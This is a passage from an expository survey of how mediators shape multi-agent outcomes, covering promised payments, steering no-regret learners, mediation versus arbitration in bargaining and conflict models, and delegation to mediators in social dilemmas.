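Payments can remove the other equilibria. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) studied an outside party that can't change the rules of a game, forbid any action or fine anyone. It can influence the agents only because they trust it to pay what it promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that no agent uses an action if another is never worse and sometimes better. They call a scheme of promised payments a $k$-implementation if it brings about the chosen outcome and the outside party ends up paying at most $k$.

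In the format game, the mediator can bring about an agreement without paying anything. Madmon and Tennenholtz have it promise 8 points to either company if that company alone chooses language. If company 2 chooses structured messages, company 1 now gets 6 from language, up from −2, and 3 from structured messages. If company 2 chooses language, company 1 gets 5 from language and −2 from structured messages. Company 2 gets 6 from language and 5 from structured messages if company 1 chooses structured messages, and 3 and −2 if company 1 chooses language. Each company now does better with language whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and the mediator pays no bonus.

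The promise works like insurance. It protects a company that follows the plan if the other company doesn't, so both can follow the plan and neither needs to claim a payment.

This version always gives company 1 its favourite format. The mediator can make it fairer by using the coin again and promising 8 points to any company that follows the coin when the other doesn't. Following the coin is then dominant for both companies, each averages 4 points, and the mediator still pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this is possible for any correlated equilibrium of a finite game in which each agent has at least two actions.

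They also point out two risks, software failures and collusion. If a fault makes one company's agent use the wrong format, the mediator owes 8 points. The companies could also clash on purpose and share the bonus. With a bonus of 8, they would have 4 points to share, less than the 8 they get by matching. A bonus above 12 would make collusion worthwhile, so a mediator that promises far more than it needs to may end up paying.

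### The price of cooperation

The free promise works because matching formats is already an equilibrium. For an arbitrary outcome $z$ in a finite game, the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big],$$

which adds up what each agent could gain by departing from $z$ alone. Payments for other situations can be as large as necessary, because those situations never arise. But if an agent is tempted to depart from $z$ while everyone else follows it, the mediator has to outbid that temptation at $z$ itself. The price is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium.

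In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so paying both agents to cooperate costs the mediator 2 a round. A bonus of exactly 1 leaves an agent indifferent when the other cooperates, so the mediator should pay slightly more to be safe. It also has to pay every round, because defection becomes dominant again if the payments stop.

The mediator spends 2 points a round to raise welfare by 2. The agents receive the payments, so the points aren't wasted, but someone has to keep supplying them. More generally, if cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$, the mediator pays $2c$ to raise welfare by $2(b-c)$. A mediator that values the agents' points as much as its own comes out ahead only if $b$ is more than twice $c$.

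Orange's operators would have been much cheaper to persuade. On a single night, the host (the operator whose turn it is) saves only 0.10 by refusing if nobody else steps in, and the others gain nothing by changing what they do. In a group of four, a payment just above 0.10 would secure a saving of 2.57. The host might still refuse, hoping that another operator will serve, which would save it 0.99. The mediator could promise to cover that 0.99 if both the host and another operator offer, and it wouldn't have to pay as long as the others wait for their turn. The Orange experiment didn't include payments, so nobody has shown that its learning agents would have responded this way.

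### Paying or punishing

A credible fine above 1 point also secures cooperation, and the mediator never has to collect it because the agents cooperate. With a bonus, the mediator has to pay every time they cooperate, so a fine is far cheaper over many rounds. This is a good reason for a platform to prefer fines.

The saving comes from the mediator having more power over the agents. Anyone with money and a good reputation can promise a bonus, but to collect a fine, the mediator needs access to the agent's money and a way to stop the agent from leaving. A possible compromise is a deposit that agents pay in advance and forfeit if they defect, so the mediator needs their consent only at the start.

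Mistaken fines also hurt agents that cooperated, whereas mistaken bonuses cost only the mediator. Suppose the mediator catches a defection with probability $q$ and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability $e$. The fine $f$ then deters defection only if $f(q-e) > 1$. If $q$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 0.1, the fine has to exceed 2.5, and an agent that always cooperates loses more than 0.25 a round on average. A fine can deter defection without anyone ever paying it only if the mediator never fines cooperators.

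Payments can also fail when the right action depends on something only the agent knows. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, the mediator wants an agent to take one action in one situation and a different action in another, but it can't see which situation the agent is in. To get the first action in the first situation, the mediator must pay at least 7 more for it than for the second action. To get the second action in the second situation, it must pay at least 1 more for that action than for the first. No pair of payments meets both conditions, however much money the mediator has.

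### Agents that learn from their rewards

The agents discussed so far understand the mediator's promises and work out their best reply. A learning agent may do neither, and may simply repeat actions that have earned high rewards. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) examines what a mediator can do with such agents if it doesn't know which learning algorithm they use.

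They assume only that each agent has little regret. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_i(T) = \max_{x_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(x_i, a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t),$$

where $a^t$ is what the agents played in round $t$ and $u_i$ includes any payments. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, if the others had moved exactly as they did. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, $R_i(T)/T$, shrinks to zero. For many standard algorithms, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

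In the prisoner's dilemma, every round of cooperation adds 1 to an agent's regret. If its regret over $T$ rounds stays below $\sqrt{T}$, it can cooperate in at most 100 of 10,000 rounds. No-regret learners therefore almost always defect. The definition of regret holds the other agent's moves fixed, so it ignores any retaliation that a defection might provoke. This means an agent can have no regret and still do badly in the long run.

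No-regret learners can also settle on a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. From three of the four starting points shown, the simulated learners ended up at the worse equilibrium.

### How much steering costs

The mediator's task is to move the agents to a chosen equilibrium while its average payment per round falls toward zero. A fixed total budget isn't enough to do this. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, two agents are at the worse of two equilibria, and the mediator has 100 points to spend. Whenever the mediator offers enough to upset the old equilibrium, the agents can play in a way that makes it pay more than half a point, so it can do this at most 200 times. In every other round, after an opening period, the agents play the old equilibrium.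 Their regret from those 200 rounds is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$ once the number of rounds $T$ is large, so they still qualify as no-regret learners.

This is a worst case. Many real learners would probably stay at the better equilibrium once they reached it, but a mediator that knows only how much regret they have can't rely on that.

A total budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough. For a simultaneous game with a target that doesn't involve randomizing, Zhang and colleagues use an insurance promise like the one in the format game and add a small reward, $\alpha$, for following the plan. The payment to an agent is

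- $\alpha$ if every agent follows the plan,
- $1+\alpha$ if this agent follows it and another doesn't,
- 0 if this agent doesn't follow it.

The extra 1 covers anything the agent could lose through the others' behaviour. Following the plan is therefore always better by at least $\alpha$, and each departure adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret. An agent with regret $R(T)$ can depart at most $R(T)/\alpha$ times. With $n$ agents, and leaving out constant factors, the share of rounds in which anyone departs is at most $nR(T)/(\alpha T)$, and the average payment to an agent is at most

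$$\alpha + \frac{nR(T)}{\alpha T}.$$

A large reward $\alpha$ is expensive, but a small one lets the agents stray more often and claim more insurance. The best compromise is $\alpha = \sqrt{nR(T)/T}$. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, both the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink as $T^{-1/4}$. Playing sixteen times as many rounds halves the bound on the average payment but raises the bound on the total eightfold, which is consistent with the result about fixed budgets. The mediator sets the reward at the start and keeps it constant, choosing a lower one the longer the agents will play.

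The mediator's payments can stay small only if the target is already an equilibrium, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not. To keep an agent cooperating without regret, the mediator must pay it about 1 point more per round for cooperating than for defecting, however long the game lasts.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, therefore allow payments that never fade, and judge the mediator by what it gains minus what it pays. In the dilemma, a mediator that counts the agents' welfare as its gain nets 2 a round whether it pays them to cooperate or leaves them alone. A lasting subsidy makes sense when the benefit is larger. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a selfish learner that can travel fast and pollute heavily, go slowly, or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. Without a subsidy, it nearly always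 travelled fast. With a simple subsidy, it took the detour more often early in each episode, and average social welfare rose significantly.

### Steering toward a random outcome

A mediator can't steer agents to every equilibrium with payments alone. Zhang and colleagues consider two agents that each gain a point if they choose the same action and lose a point otherwise. The mediator wants them to randomize independently, perhaps because a third party suffers whenever they match. Randomizing this way is an equilibrium, but if the game with payments added also has a non-random equilibrium, learning agents can always play that instead. Then either they match, which the mediator doesn't want, or they choose different actions because the mediator is paying each of them at least 2. If the payments leave no non-random equilibrium, the mediator still has to accept matches or make substantial payments.

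Advice solves the problem because the mediator does the randomizing and tells each agent privately what to play. Obeying the mediator is then a single, non-random strategy, so the mediator can steer agents to it with the same small reward and insurance. The method reaches any correlated equilibrium, including the coin flip in the format game. Small payments are therefore enough to make agents reliably follow advice they might have ignored, provided that obeying is already in each agent's interest when the others obey.

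### What the mediator can see

When agents move once and simultaneously, the mediator can work out these payments from their actions. In a game with several stages, it may see only the moves the agents made, not what they would have done if play had gone differently. This makes steering harder because the mediator wants to insure an agent against the others departing from the target, but play may rarely reach a point where the mediator can do so without also paying agents that are already at the target.

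Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed cap on a single payment, there is a game in which steering fails, even toward the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Their example is a stag hunt with $n$ players, where the useful payment is owed so rarely that its size must grow in proportion to $n$. Steering becomes possible if the cap can rise with the number of rounds $T$, roughly as $T^{1/8}$. The bound on the average payment then shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

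The mediator also has to know the agents' payoffs, which is difficult on an open platform. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show how it can learn them. Their mediator lowers the payment for whatever the agent is doing and raises it for the alternatives. Over time this evens out the total rewards, so the mediator can infer the differences in the agent's own payoffs from the average payments. If defecting is worth 1 more to an agent, the payment for cooperating settles at about 1 more than the payment for defecting. Trying one payment after another and watching when the agent switches doesn't work well, because a learner's behaviour still reflects earlier payments. With several agents, the mediator also uses signals to hold the others' behaviour steady while it studies one of them.

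That method works only in simultaneous games. In November 2026, Yorulmaz and Başar extended it to games with several stages in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Their mediator doesn't know the agents' payoffs and sees only the moves they make, yet it finds the best correlated equilibrium while steering them toward it. This answers a question Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open. The table compares the rates in games with several stages, assuming that regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and omitting logarithmic factors.

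| What the mediator sees | What it knows at the start | Average payment | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strategies | Payoffs and target | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Full strategies | Payoffs only | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ |
| Moves made | Payoffs and target | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Moves made | Neither | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |

The result in the last row, from Yorulmaz and Başar, relies on a stronger assumption about the agents. The mediator attaches a label to each round, and each agent must learn separately under each label, as if it had never played under the others. An agent's owner could program it to do this but has no obvious reason to.

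### Steering in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested steering in four small games with several stages: three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature version of Battleship, a game in which a smuggler can bribe a sheriff, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. All the agents learned with CFR+, an algorithm often used for poker. The researchers calculated the target equilibrium in advance, choosing the one with the highest social welfare. In poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, they instead chose the equilibrium that most favoured the first player. They let the agents play ten rounds without payments before they began to steer.

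Steering moved the agents toward the target in every game. Higher payment caps made steering faster but more expensive. In most cases, a small fixed cap was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds, although the theory guarantees success only if the cap can grow.

These results suggest that ordinary learners are easier to steer than worst-case learners. But the mediator knew the payoffs, every agent used the same algorithm, and the researchers adjusted the small reward during play, whereas the theorem keeps it constant. They also didn't test language-model agents, which may not keep their regret low.

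### Planners that learn to tax

Taxes combine fines and bonuses. The planner collects from some agents and pays others, so it needs no outside money, but it must be able to compel payment. *The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a planner to set taxes for simulated workers who were learning at the same time. Its taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, including a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and remained effective when workers learned to game them. In an experiment with human participants, the trade-off was only about as good as under the Saez formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that training is unstable because the planner and workers keep changing in response to each other, and that the ranking of tax systems depends on how one defines welfare. More recent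 planners use language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used one to set taxes for 100 simulated workers, all run on a small Llama model. Welfare, with extra weight on low earners, was 93% higher than under US federal rates, but a simple search over tax rates raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner beat the Saez formula, whereas the planner in *LLM Economist* fell short of its Saez benchmarks. Each team simulated its own population, so the difference may come from the workers as much as from the planners.

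## Can a mediator without power to compel do as well as an arbitrator?

A mediator that knows what an agent would gain by defecting can offer it a larger payment to cooperate. But in many negotiations, each side knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its product is or how well it would do without a deal. Each side then has a reason to misrepresent its position, and a deal that would benefit both can fail.

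A mediator can help by hearing each side in private and controlling how much the other side learns. An arbitrator also hears both sides, but its decision is binding, so comparing the two also compares recommended rules with imposed ones. Whether a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator depends on what the parties are hiding.

### An expert with a reason to exaggerate

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares direct talk, mediation and arbitration in a standard model of advice. Suppose a department knows how much money a project deserves, $x$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Headquarters has to choose a budget $y$ without knowing $x$. Headquarters loses $(y-x)^2$, so it wants to pay exactly $x$. The department loses $(y-x-b)^2$, so it wants a budget of $x+b$.

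Suppose $b = 0.2$. If headquarters believed every figure, the department would add 0.2 to each one, so headquarters can't trust exact figures. The department can still credibly report whether $x$ is below or above 0.1. Headquarters then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, 0.05 or 0.55. A department with $x$ at exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both budgets, so a department with a lower $x$ prefers to report "below" and one with a higher $x$ prefers to report "above".

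A mediator can get more information from the department by making deliberate errors. The department reports $x$ in private. If $x$ is below 0.2, the mediator recommends a budget of 0.2. If $x$ is higher, it recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 otherwise. Headquarters is free to ignore the recommendation but has no reason to, because each recommended budget equals the average of $x$ in the cases where the mediator recommends it.

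Without the errors, headquarters would know that a low recommendation meant $x$ was below 0.2, and it would pay only 0.1. A department just under 0.2 wants almost 0.4, so it would rather exaggerate and get 0.6. With the errors, a low recommendation sometimes comes from a high report, so headquarters pays 0.2, which is close enough to what the department wants that it reports honestly. The errors destroy some information, but the department reveals more than they destroy. *Mediated Disclosure* (2026) summarizes a broader result that Kamenica and Lin have since proved, that in nearly all games of this kind, mediation beats direct talk exactly when the expert values the mediator's ability to randomize.

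The best arbitrator lets the department choose any budget up to 0.8. A department with $x$ below 0.6 takes $x + 0.2$, and the others take 0.8. Headquarters overpays in most cases, but the budget closely tracks $x$, which the department knows. The arbitrator needs binding power because the department's choice usually reveals $x$ exactly, and headquarters would cut the budget to $x$ if it could.

| Procedure | Average loss to headquarters | Loss at $b = 0.2$ |
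|---|---|---|
| No communication | $1/12$ | 0.083 |
| One direct message | $\frac{1}{12j^2} + \frac{(j^2-1)b^2}{3}$ | 0.061 |
| Mediator | $\frac{b(1-b)}{3}$ | 0.053 |
| Arbitrator | $b^2 - \frac{4b^3}{3}$ | 0.029 |

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the formula for a direct message, where $j$ is the largest number of different messages the expert can credibly send. Here $j$ is 2.

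The mediator's loss exceeds the arbitrator's by $b(1-2b)^2/3$, where $b$ is the level of conflict, so binding power helps whenever $b$ is between 0 and 1/2. None of the procedures helps when $b$ is 1/2 or more. Two rounds of direct talk do as well as a mediator when $b$ is at most 1/8, but Goltsman and colleagues prove that no finite conversation does when $b$ is between 1/8 and 1/2.

### Keeping the peace by hiding weakness

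*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses a dispute in which the power to bind the two sides is worthless. The sides contest a pie worth 1. Each is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. If either refuses a settlement, they go to war, which shrinks the pie.

The numbers here come from a laboratory version in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020). War leaves a pie of 0.7. Evenly matched sides get 0.35 each, while a strong side facing a weak one takes all 0.7. Half of all players are strong.

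Peace is always possible if both sides know each other's strength. Two equals can split the pie evenly, and a strong side can take 0.7 of it and leave a weak side 0.3. But when each side knows only its own strength, a strong side expects $(0.7 + 0.35)/2 = 0.525$ from war and turns down an even split. A weak side also has a reason to claim to be strong, because if every pair settled according to its claims, it would average 0.6 by lying and 0.4 by being honest. Deterring lies therefore requires some risk of war between two sides that both claim to be strong.

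The table shows how much risk each procedure needs. In open talks, the sides announce their strength to each other and a public lottery decides whether the talks break down.

| Claims | Open talks | Mediator | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Even split | Even split | Even split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 five times in eight, otherwise an even split | 0.625 and 0.375 |
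| Both strong | Even split one time in five, otherwise war | Even split half the time, otherwise war | Even split half the time, otherwise war |
| **Chance of peace** | **0.8** | **0.875** | **0.875** |

The mediator sometimes proposes an even split to a strong side that faces a weak one. In open talks, the strong side would refuse and fight for 0.7. Here it can't tell whom it faces. Out of sixteen disputes, a strong side meets eight weak opponents and receives the even offer against three of them. It also meets eight strong opponents and receives the even offer against four. An even offer therefore comes with a 3/7 chance that the opponent is weak, and refusing it yields

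$$\tfrac{3}{7}(0.7) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.35) = 0.5.$$

That is exactly what the mediator offers, so the strong side has no reason to refuse.

These even offers also make honesty more attractive to a weak side, which sometimes gets 0.5 from a strong opponent instead of 0.3 if it is honest, and sometimes gets 0.5 from a weak opponent instead of 0.7 if it lies. When the mediator lets only half of the disputes between strong sides end in war, honesty and lying both average 0.4375, so a weak side gains nothing by lying. In open talks, four-fifths of those disputes must end in war to deter lying.

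An arbitrator doesn't need to hide anything, because it can order a weak side to give a strong one 0.625 even if the strong side would rather reject that amount. But the arbitrator can't force anyone into arbitration, and a strong side that expects less than 0.525 will fight instead. The order of 0.625 is just enough to bring it in. The mediator gives the strong side the same amount on average, since $\frac{5}{8}(0.7) + \frac{3}{8}(0.5) = 0.625$. Hörner and colleagues prove that the chance of peace is the same under both procedures for every combination of parameters in their model.

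Whether a mediator improves on open talks depends on the odds $\lambda$ that a player is strong and on a payoff ratio $\gamma$. This ratio divides what a strong side gains by fighting a weak opponent, rather than splitting evenly, by what it loses by fighting a strong one. In the example, $\gamma$ is $0.2/0.15 = 4/3$ and $\lambda$ is 1. If $\lambda$ is above $\gamma$, strong sides are so common that everyone accepts an even split. The mediator does strictly better than open talks if $\lambda$ is between $\gamma/2$ and $\gamma$, which with these payoffs means that between 40% and 57% of players are strong.

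If $\lambda$ is below $\gamma/2$ and $\gamma$ is at least 1, open talks do as well as mediation. Suppose half of players are strong, war leaves 0.8 of the prize, and a strong side wins nine-tenths of that against a weak one. Then $\gamma$ is 2.2, hiding weakness doesn't help, and the two sides keep the peace two-thirds of the time with or without a mediator.

A mediator also helps whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, which happens when war is very destructive. In that case, a strong side might pose as weak and attack once it learns that its opponent really is weak. The mediator prevents this by sometimes proposing an uneven split to two weak sides, so that neither can be sure whether the other is weak.

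### Why this advice works when advice to cooperate fails

Advice fails in the prisoner's dilemma because an agent does better by defecting whatever it believes about the other. In the dispute over the pie, the best choice depends on the opponent. A strong side gains 0.2 by refusing an even split with a weak opponent and loses 0.15 by refusing one with a strong opponent. It should therefore accept if the chance that the opponent is weak is at most 3/7, and the mediator can keep the chance within that limit by choosing when to propose the split. A third party that manages information can prevent some wars because hidden information causes them, but it can't remove the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

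In many real deals, the parties must both reach an agreement and keep it. Hörner and colleagues assume that once both sides accept a settlement, each receives its share. If a side could accept and then seize the other's share, the negotiation would end in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where the mediator's recommendation would fail. For example, two software agents could use a mediator to agree on a price, but they would still need payment or enforcement to make sure the goods arrive.

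### What the mediator needs

The mediator has to meet each side separately and keep what it hears confidential, which diplomats call shuttle diplomacy. A mediator that only hosts open talks gets the same result as open talks without a mediator. The mediator may also have to keep the secret after the negotiation ends, because a strong side that accepted half and later learned that its opponent was weak would want to fight after all.

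Hörner and colleagues also assume a neutral mediator that only wants to make war as unlikely as possible and has no money or information of its own. Their result also depends on what each side keeps secret. Fey and Ramsay, whose work they discuss, found no advantage for mediation when each side's secret is its own cost of war. The opponent's cost doesn't affect what a side would win by fighting, so hiding that cost makes no difference.

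The hardest requirement is that the mediator must sometimes walk away. When both sides claim to be strong, an even split would satisfy them, yet the mediator has to let half of these disputes end in war. If it always proposed the split, weak sides would claim to be strong too. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that can't commit to walking away may do no better than the two sides talking directly.

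An arbitrator without this commitment does even worse, because strong sides won't go to it. If it always imposes peace, a weak side can make the same claim as a strong one and get the same result. Both then average 0.5, which is less than the 0.525 a strong side expects from war.

Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, found a similar problem in trade. An intermediary that wants buyers and sellers to gain can't credibly commit to blocking a sale it believes is beneficial, which makes it less useful to them. A software mediator may have an advantage here because its operator can publish the rule and let the program carry it out, provided the parties trust the operator not to step in.

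### A test with human players

Casella and colleagues gave people a mediator of this kind. They ran twelve sessions with twelve participants each, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs divided 100 points, but conflict reduced the total to 70. Each player had a one-half chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-third chance in the others. The computer assigned new strengths and partners every round.

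Everyone played 20 rounds of direct talk and 20 rounds with a computer mediator that followed the theoretically best rule. A screen showed the rule throughout. In another part, participants took turns as the mediator. The mediator earned 60 points if both sides accepted the proposal, 20 if either side refused it, and 40 for walking away.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory, computer mediator |
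|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Peace (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

The computer mediator made weak players far more honest, as Hörner and colleagues would expect, but it didn't make peace more common. The small differences between the computer and direct talk were not significant. Human mediators did significantly worse than direct talk once Casella and colleagues controlled for the mix of strong and weak players.

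One reason is that many weak players still lied, so the computer often received two claims of strength and withdrew. Another is that, when half of the players were strong, honest strong players rejected more than a third of the even splits they were offered. The rule's design causes this second problem. If everybody is honest, a strong player who receives an even offer is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so any lying by weak players makes fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the chance that an even offer comes with a weak opponent rises from 42.9% to 43.7%, and fighting earns 50.3 points instead of 50. A strong player has even less reason to accept if it expects other strong players to refuse, because its acceptance then affects the outcome only against weak opponents.

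Very little money was at stake in these decisions. Participants' mistakes lost them few points individually but caused many conflicts. Learning agents may well have the same difficulty, because a difference of a third of a point gives them almost nothing to learn from.

A designer could leave a margin for error. With half of players strong, the mediator could propose an even split to a quarter of the unequal pairs and to two-fifths of the strong pairs. In theory, the chance of peace would fall from 0.875 to 0.85, but a strong side would earn about 1.5 points more out of 100 by accepting an even offer than by fighting. Casella and colleagues didn't test a rule like this. The margin might not be enough, because the computer also fell well short of the theory when a third of players were strong, even though its rule in that case didn't hide anything.

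The only other laboratory test of a mediation rule they knew of had a somewhat better result. Blume, Lai and Lim studied an expert advising a decision-maker, with a mediator that garbled some messages. Mediation increased honesty and raised payoffs moderately, but by less than it could have in theory.

### Buyers and sellers

A mediator in a market may be unable to give useful advice. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Fan, Shen and colleagues studied a seller who knows an item's quality and a buyer who knows only its own tastes. Better items cost the seller more to provide. The mediator hears from both, sets a price for each side and recommends whether to trade. Fan and colleagues prove that if both sides report honestly and want to follow every recommendation, the mediator must either always or never recommend trade.

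Regardless of what the mediator recommends, a seller wants to sell if it would receive more than its cost and doesn't if it would receive less. Sellers would also all claim whichever quality brings the highest payment, so the mediator can offer only one price that attracts any of them. Only sellers with cheap, low-quality items accept it.

Suppose used cars cost their sellers anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the buyer values each car at one and a half times its cost. If the mediator pays sellers 0.5, a recommendation to trade means that the car costs its seller less than 0.5 and is worth 0.375 to the buyer on average. A recommendation not to trade means that the car costs more than 0.5 and is worth 1.125 to the buyer on average. The buyer will follow both recommendations only if the price it pays is at most 0.375 and at least 1.125, which is impossible.

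Fan and colleagues set a strict standard for obedience. When the mediator recommends not trading, they require that the buyer not want the car, as if the buyer's consent alone could complete the sale. In their market the seller has to agree too, so a buyer that ignores this advice gains nothing if the seller follows it. The result therefore rules out advice that both sides would endorse, which is a stricter requirement than advice that neither side can gain by ignoring.

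The mediator can give informative advice if it can veto sales, because the buyer can then no longer ignore a "no". The mediator that earns the most revenue lets through only items below a certain quality, which discourages sellers of good items from taking part. Advice can also work without a veto if every item costs the seller the same. The mediator then pays the seller exactly that cost, so the seller is willing to follow any recommendation, and the mediator recommends trade when the quality is high enough.

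### Firms that report to the same adviser

In the dispute over the pie, each side could only accept or refuse. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) consider players that each have private information and can choose any action, such as a price. They assume that each player wants to raise its action when the others raise theirs. One of their motivating examples is RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents.

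If each firm's secret is its production cost, a mediator can't get any useful information from the firms. High-cost firms charge high prices, so if a firm reported high costs, the others would expect it to charge a high price and would raise their own. Every firm would welcome that, but low-cost firms would gain the most because they earn more on each extra sale, so they would claim high costs. Dai and Merotto prove that no mediation scheme overcomes this, however costs vary between firms, and that letting the mediator pay firms according to their reports doesn't help.

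With secrets about demand, by contrast, the firms that should report high demand are the ones that benefit most from doing so, because a firm with high demand charges more and also gains more when its rivals charge more. A firm with low demand is still tempted to exaggerate, because an honest report lowers the prices it can expect from its rivals. The mediator can make up for this by giving the firm information. In Dai and Merotto's scheme, each firm reports whether its demand is above or below a cutoff, and if all report low demand, the mediator sometimes announces this. Only firms that reported low demand learn anything from whether the announcement comes, because a firm that reported high demand already knows it won't.

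The information is valuable enough only if demand can fall far below its average. In one example, two firms have no production costs, and each loses half a unit of sales when it raises its own price by 1 and gains a quarter of a unit when its rival raises its price by 1. Mediation can work here only if the lowest possible demand, measured at prices of zero, is less than a fifth of the average. Public messages between the firms never work in this market as long as prices exceed costs, so mediation again depends on the mediator's confidentiality.

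When communication does work, firms benefit regardless of their demand. Their average price stays the same, but each can adjust its own price to what the others are likely to charge. They could earn more if the mediator didn't have to rely on their reports. If firms give it access to their data before they know what the data will show, they have no chance to lie. The operators of AI agents could do something similar by connecting a mediator directly to their records, though they would have to trust it with everything in those records.

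## Does cooperation follow when agents can let a mediator act for them?

A mediator that plays for the agents that delegate to it can get self-interested agents to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without paying them. Advice can't do this, and a mediator that pays agents to cooperate has to keep paying.

### The dilemma with a third action

Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* adds a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to a mediator. As before, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone.

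| | B defects | B cooperates | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B defects, the mediator defects for A, so A gets 1, the same as if A had defected directly. If B cooperates, the mediator also defects for A, and A gets 3, which is again what A would get by defecting directly. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than playing alone, and it is better whenever B delegates. The same holds for B. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a mediated equilibrium: everyone delegates, and no agent gains by withdrawing.

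Universal refusal to delegate is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If B delegates with probability $p$, A gains $p$ on average by delegating instead of defecting. A learning agent that occasionally tries each action should detect this gain, although at first it may be too small to learn from quickly.

When both agents delegate, they also cannot both gain by withdrawing together, because no outcome gives both more than 2. Joint withdrawals are harder to prevent in larger groups. Tennenholtz reports that in a symmetric game with $n$ agents, some mediator can reach the highest welfare and deter every group of up to $k$ agents from withdrawing if $k!$ divides $n$. With 10 agents, this result covers groups of up to two, and with 25 it covers only single agents.

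Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, give an example where a mediator can't deter a group from withdrawing. Five agents vote, and the option with the most votes wins. If one agent refuses to delegate, the mediator can cast the other four votes for the option that agent likes least. But if three agents withdraw and vote together, the mediator has only two votes and can't outvote them.

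### A mediator that learns what to do

In a more complicated game, people may not know in advance what rule the mediator should follow, so Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the agents with reinforcement learning. Each agent learned only from its own rewards and had one extra action, to commit to the mediator. The mediator saw which agents had committed and what they observed, then chose actions for them.

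The simplest version, which they call naive, maximizes the total return of the group $C$ that has committed:

$$\max \sum_{j \in C} V_j(C),$$

where $V_j(C)$ is the return agent $j$ can expect when the members of $C$ are committed.

This is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. When only one agent commits, the mediator's best move for that agent is to defect, so it learns to punish the other agent without being told to. Ivanov and colleagues used a harsher dilemma than the one above. Each agent got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got −5. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, the two agents committed 96% and 97% of the time. The mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both had committed and at most 1% of the time when only one had.

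### Free-riding on a mediator

Adding a third agent creates a new problem, because the mediator's cooperation can benefit an agent that hasn't committed. In a public-goods game, each of $N$ agents can contribute 1 point to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by $m$ and divides it equally among all agents, including those that gave nothing.

With three agents and $m = 2$, each contribution returns 2/3 of a point to every agent. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two commit, the naive mediator still contributes for both, because each then gains $4/3 - 1 = 1/3$. The third agent gains 4/3 without contributing, which is more than the 1 it would gain by committing. Neither committed agent gains by leaving, since the mediator would then stop contributing for the other and both would get nothing. Two agents therefore commit while the third free-rides, which yields two-thirds of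 the possible welfare, close to the 65% that Ivanov and colleagues measured.

In larger groups, the naive mediator achieved almost nothing. With ten agents and $m = 2$, committed agents gain from contributing only if there are at least six of them. An agent gains 0.2 by committing if exactly five others have committed, but gives up 0.8 if six or more others have. If each agent commits a third of the time, as it might early in training, exactly five others commit 10% of the time and six or more commit 4% of the time, so an agent loses more on average by committing than it gains. Agents therefore learn to commit less often, and groups of six rarely form.

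### Making commitment worthwhile

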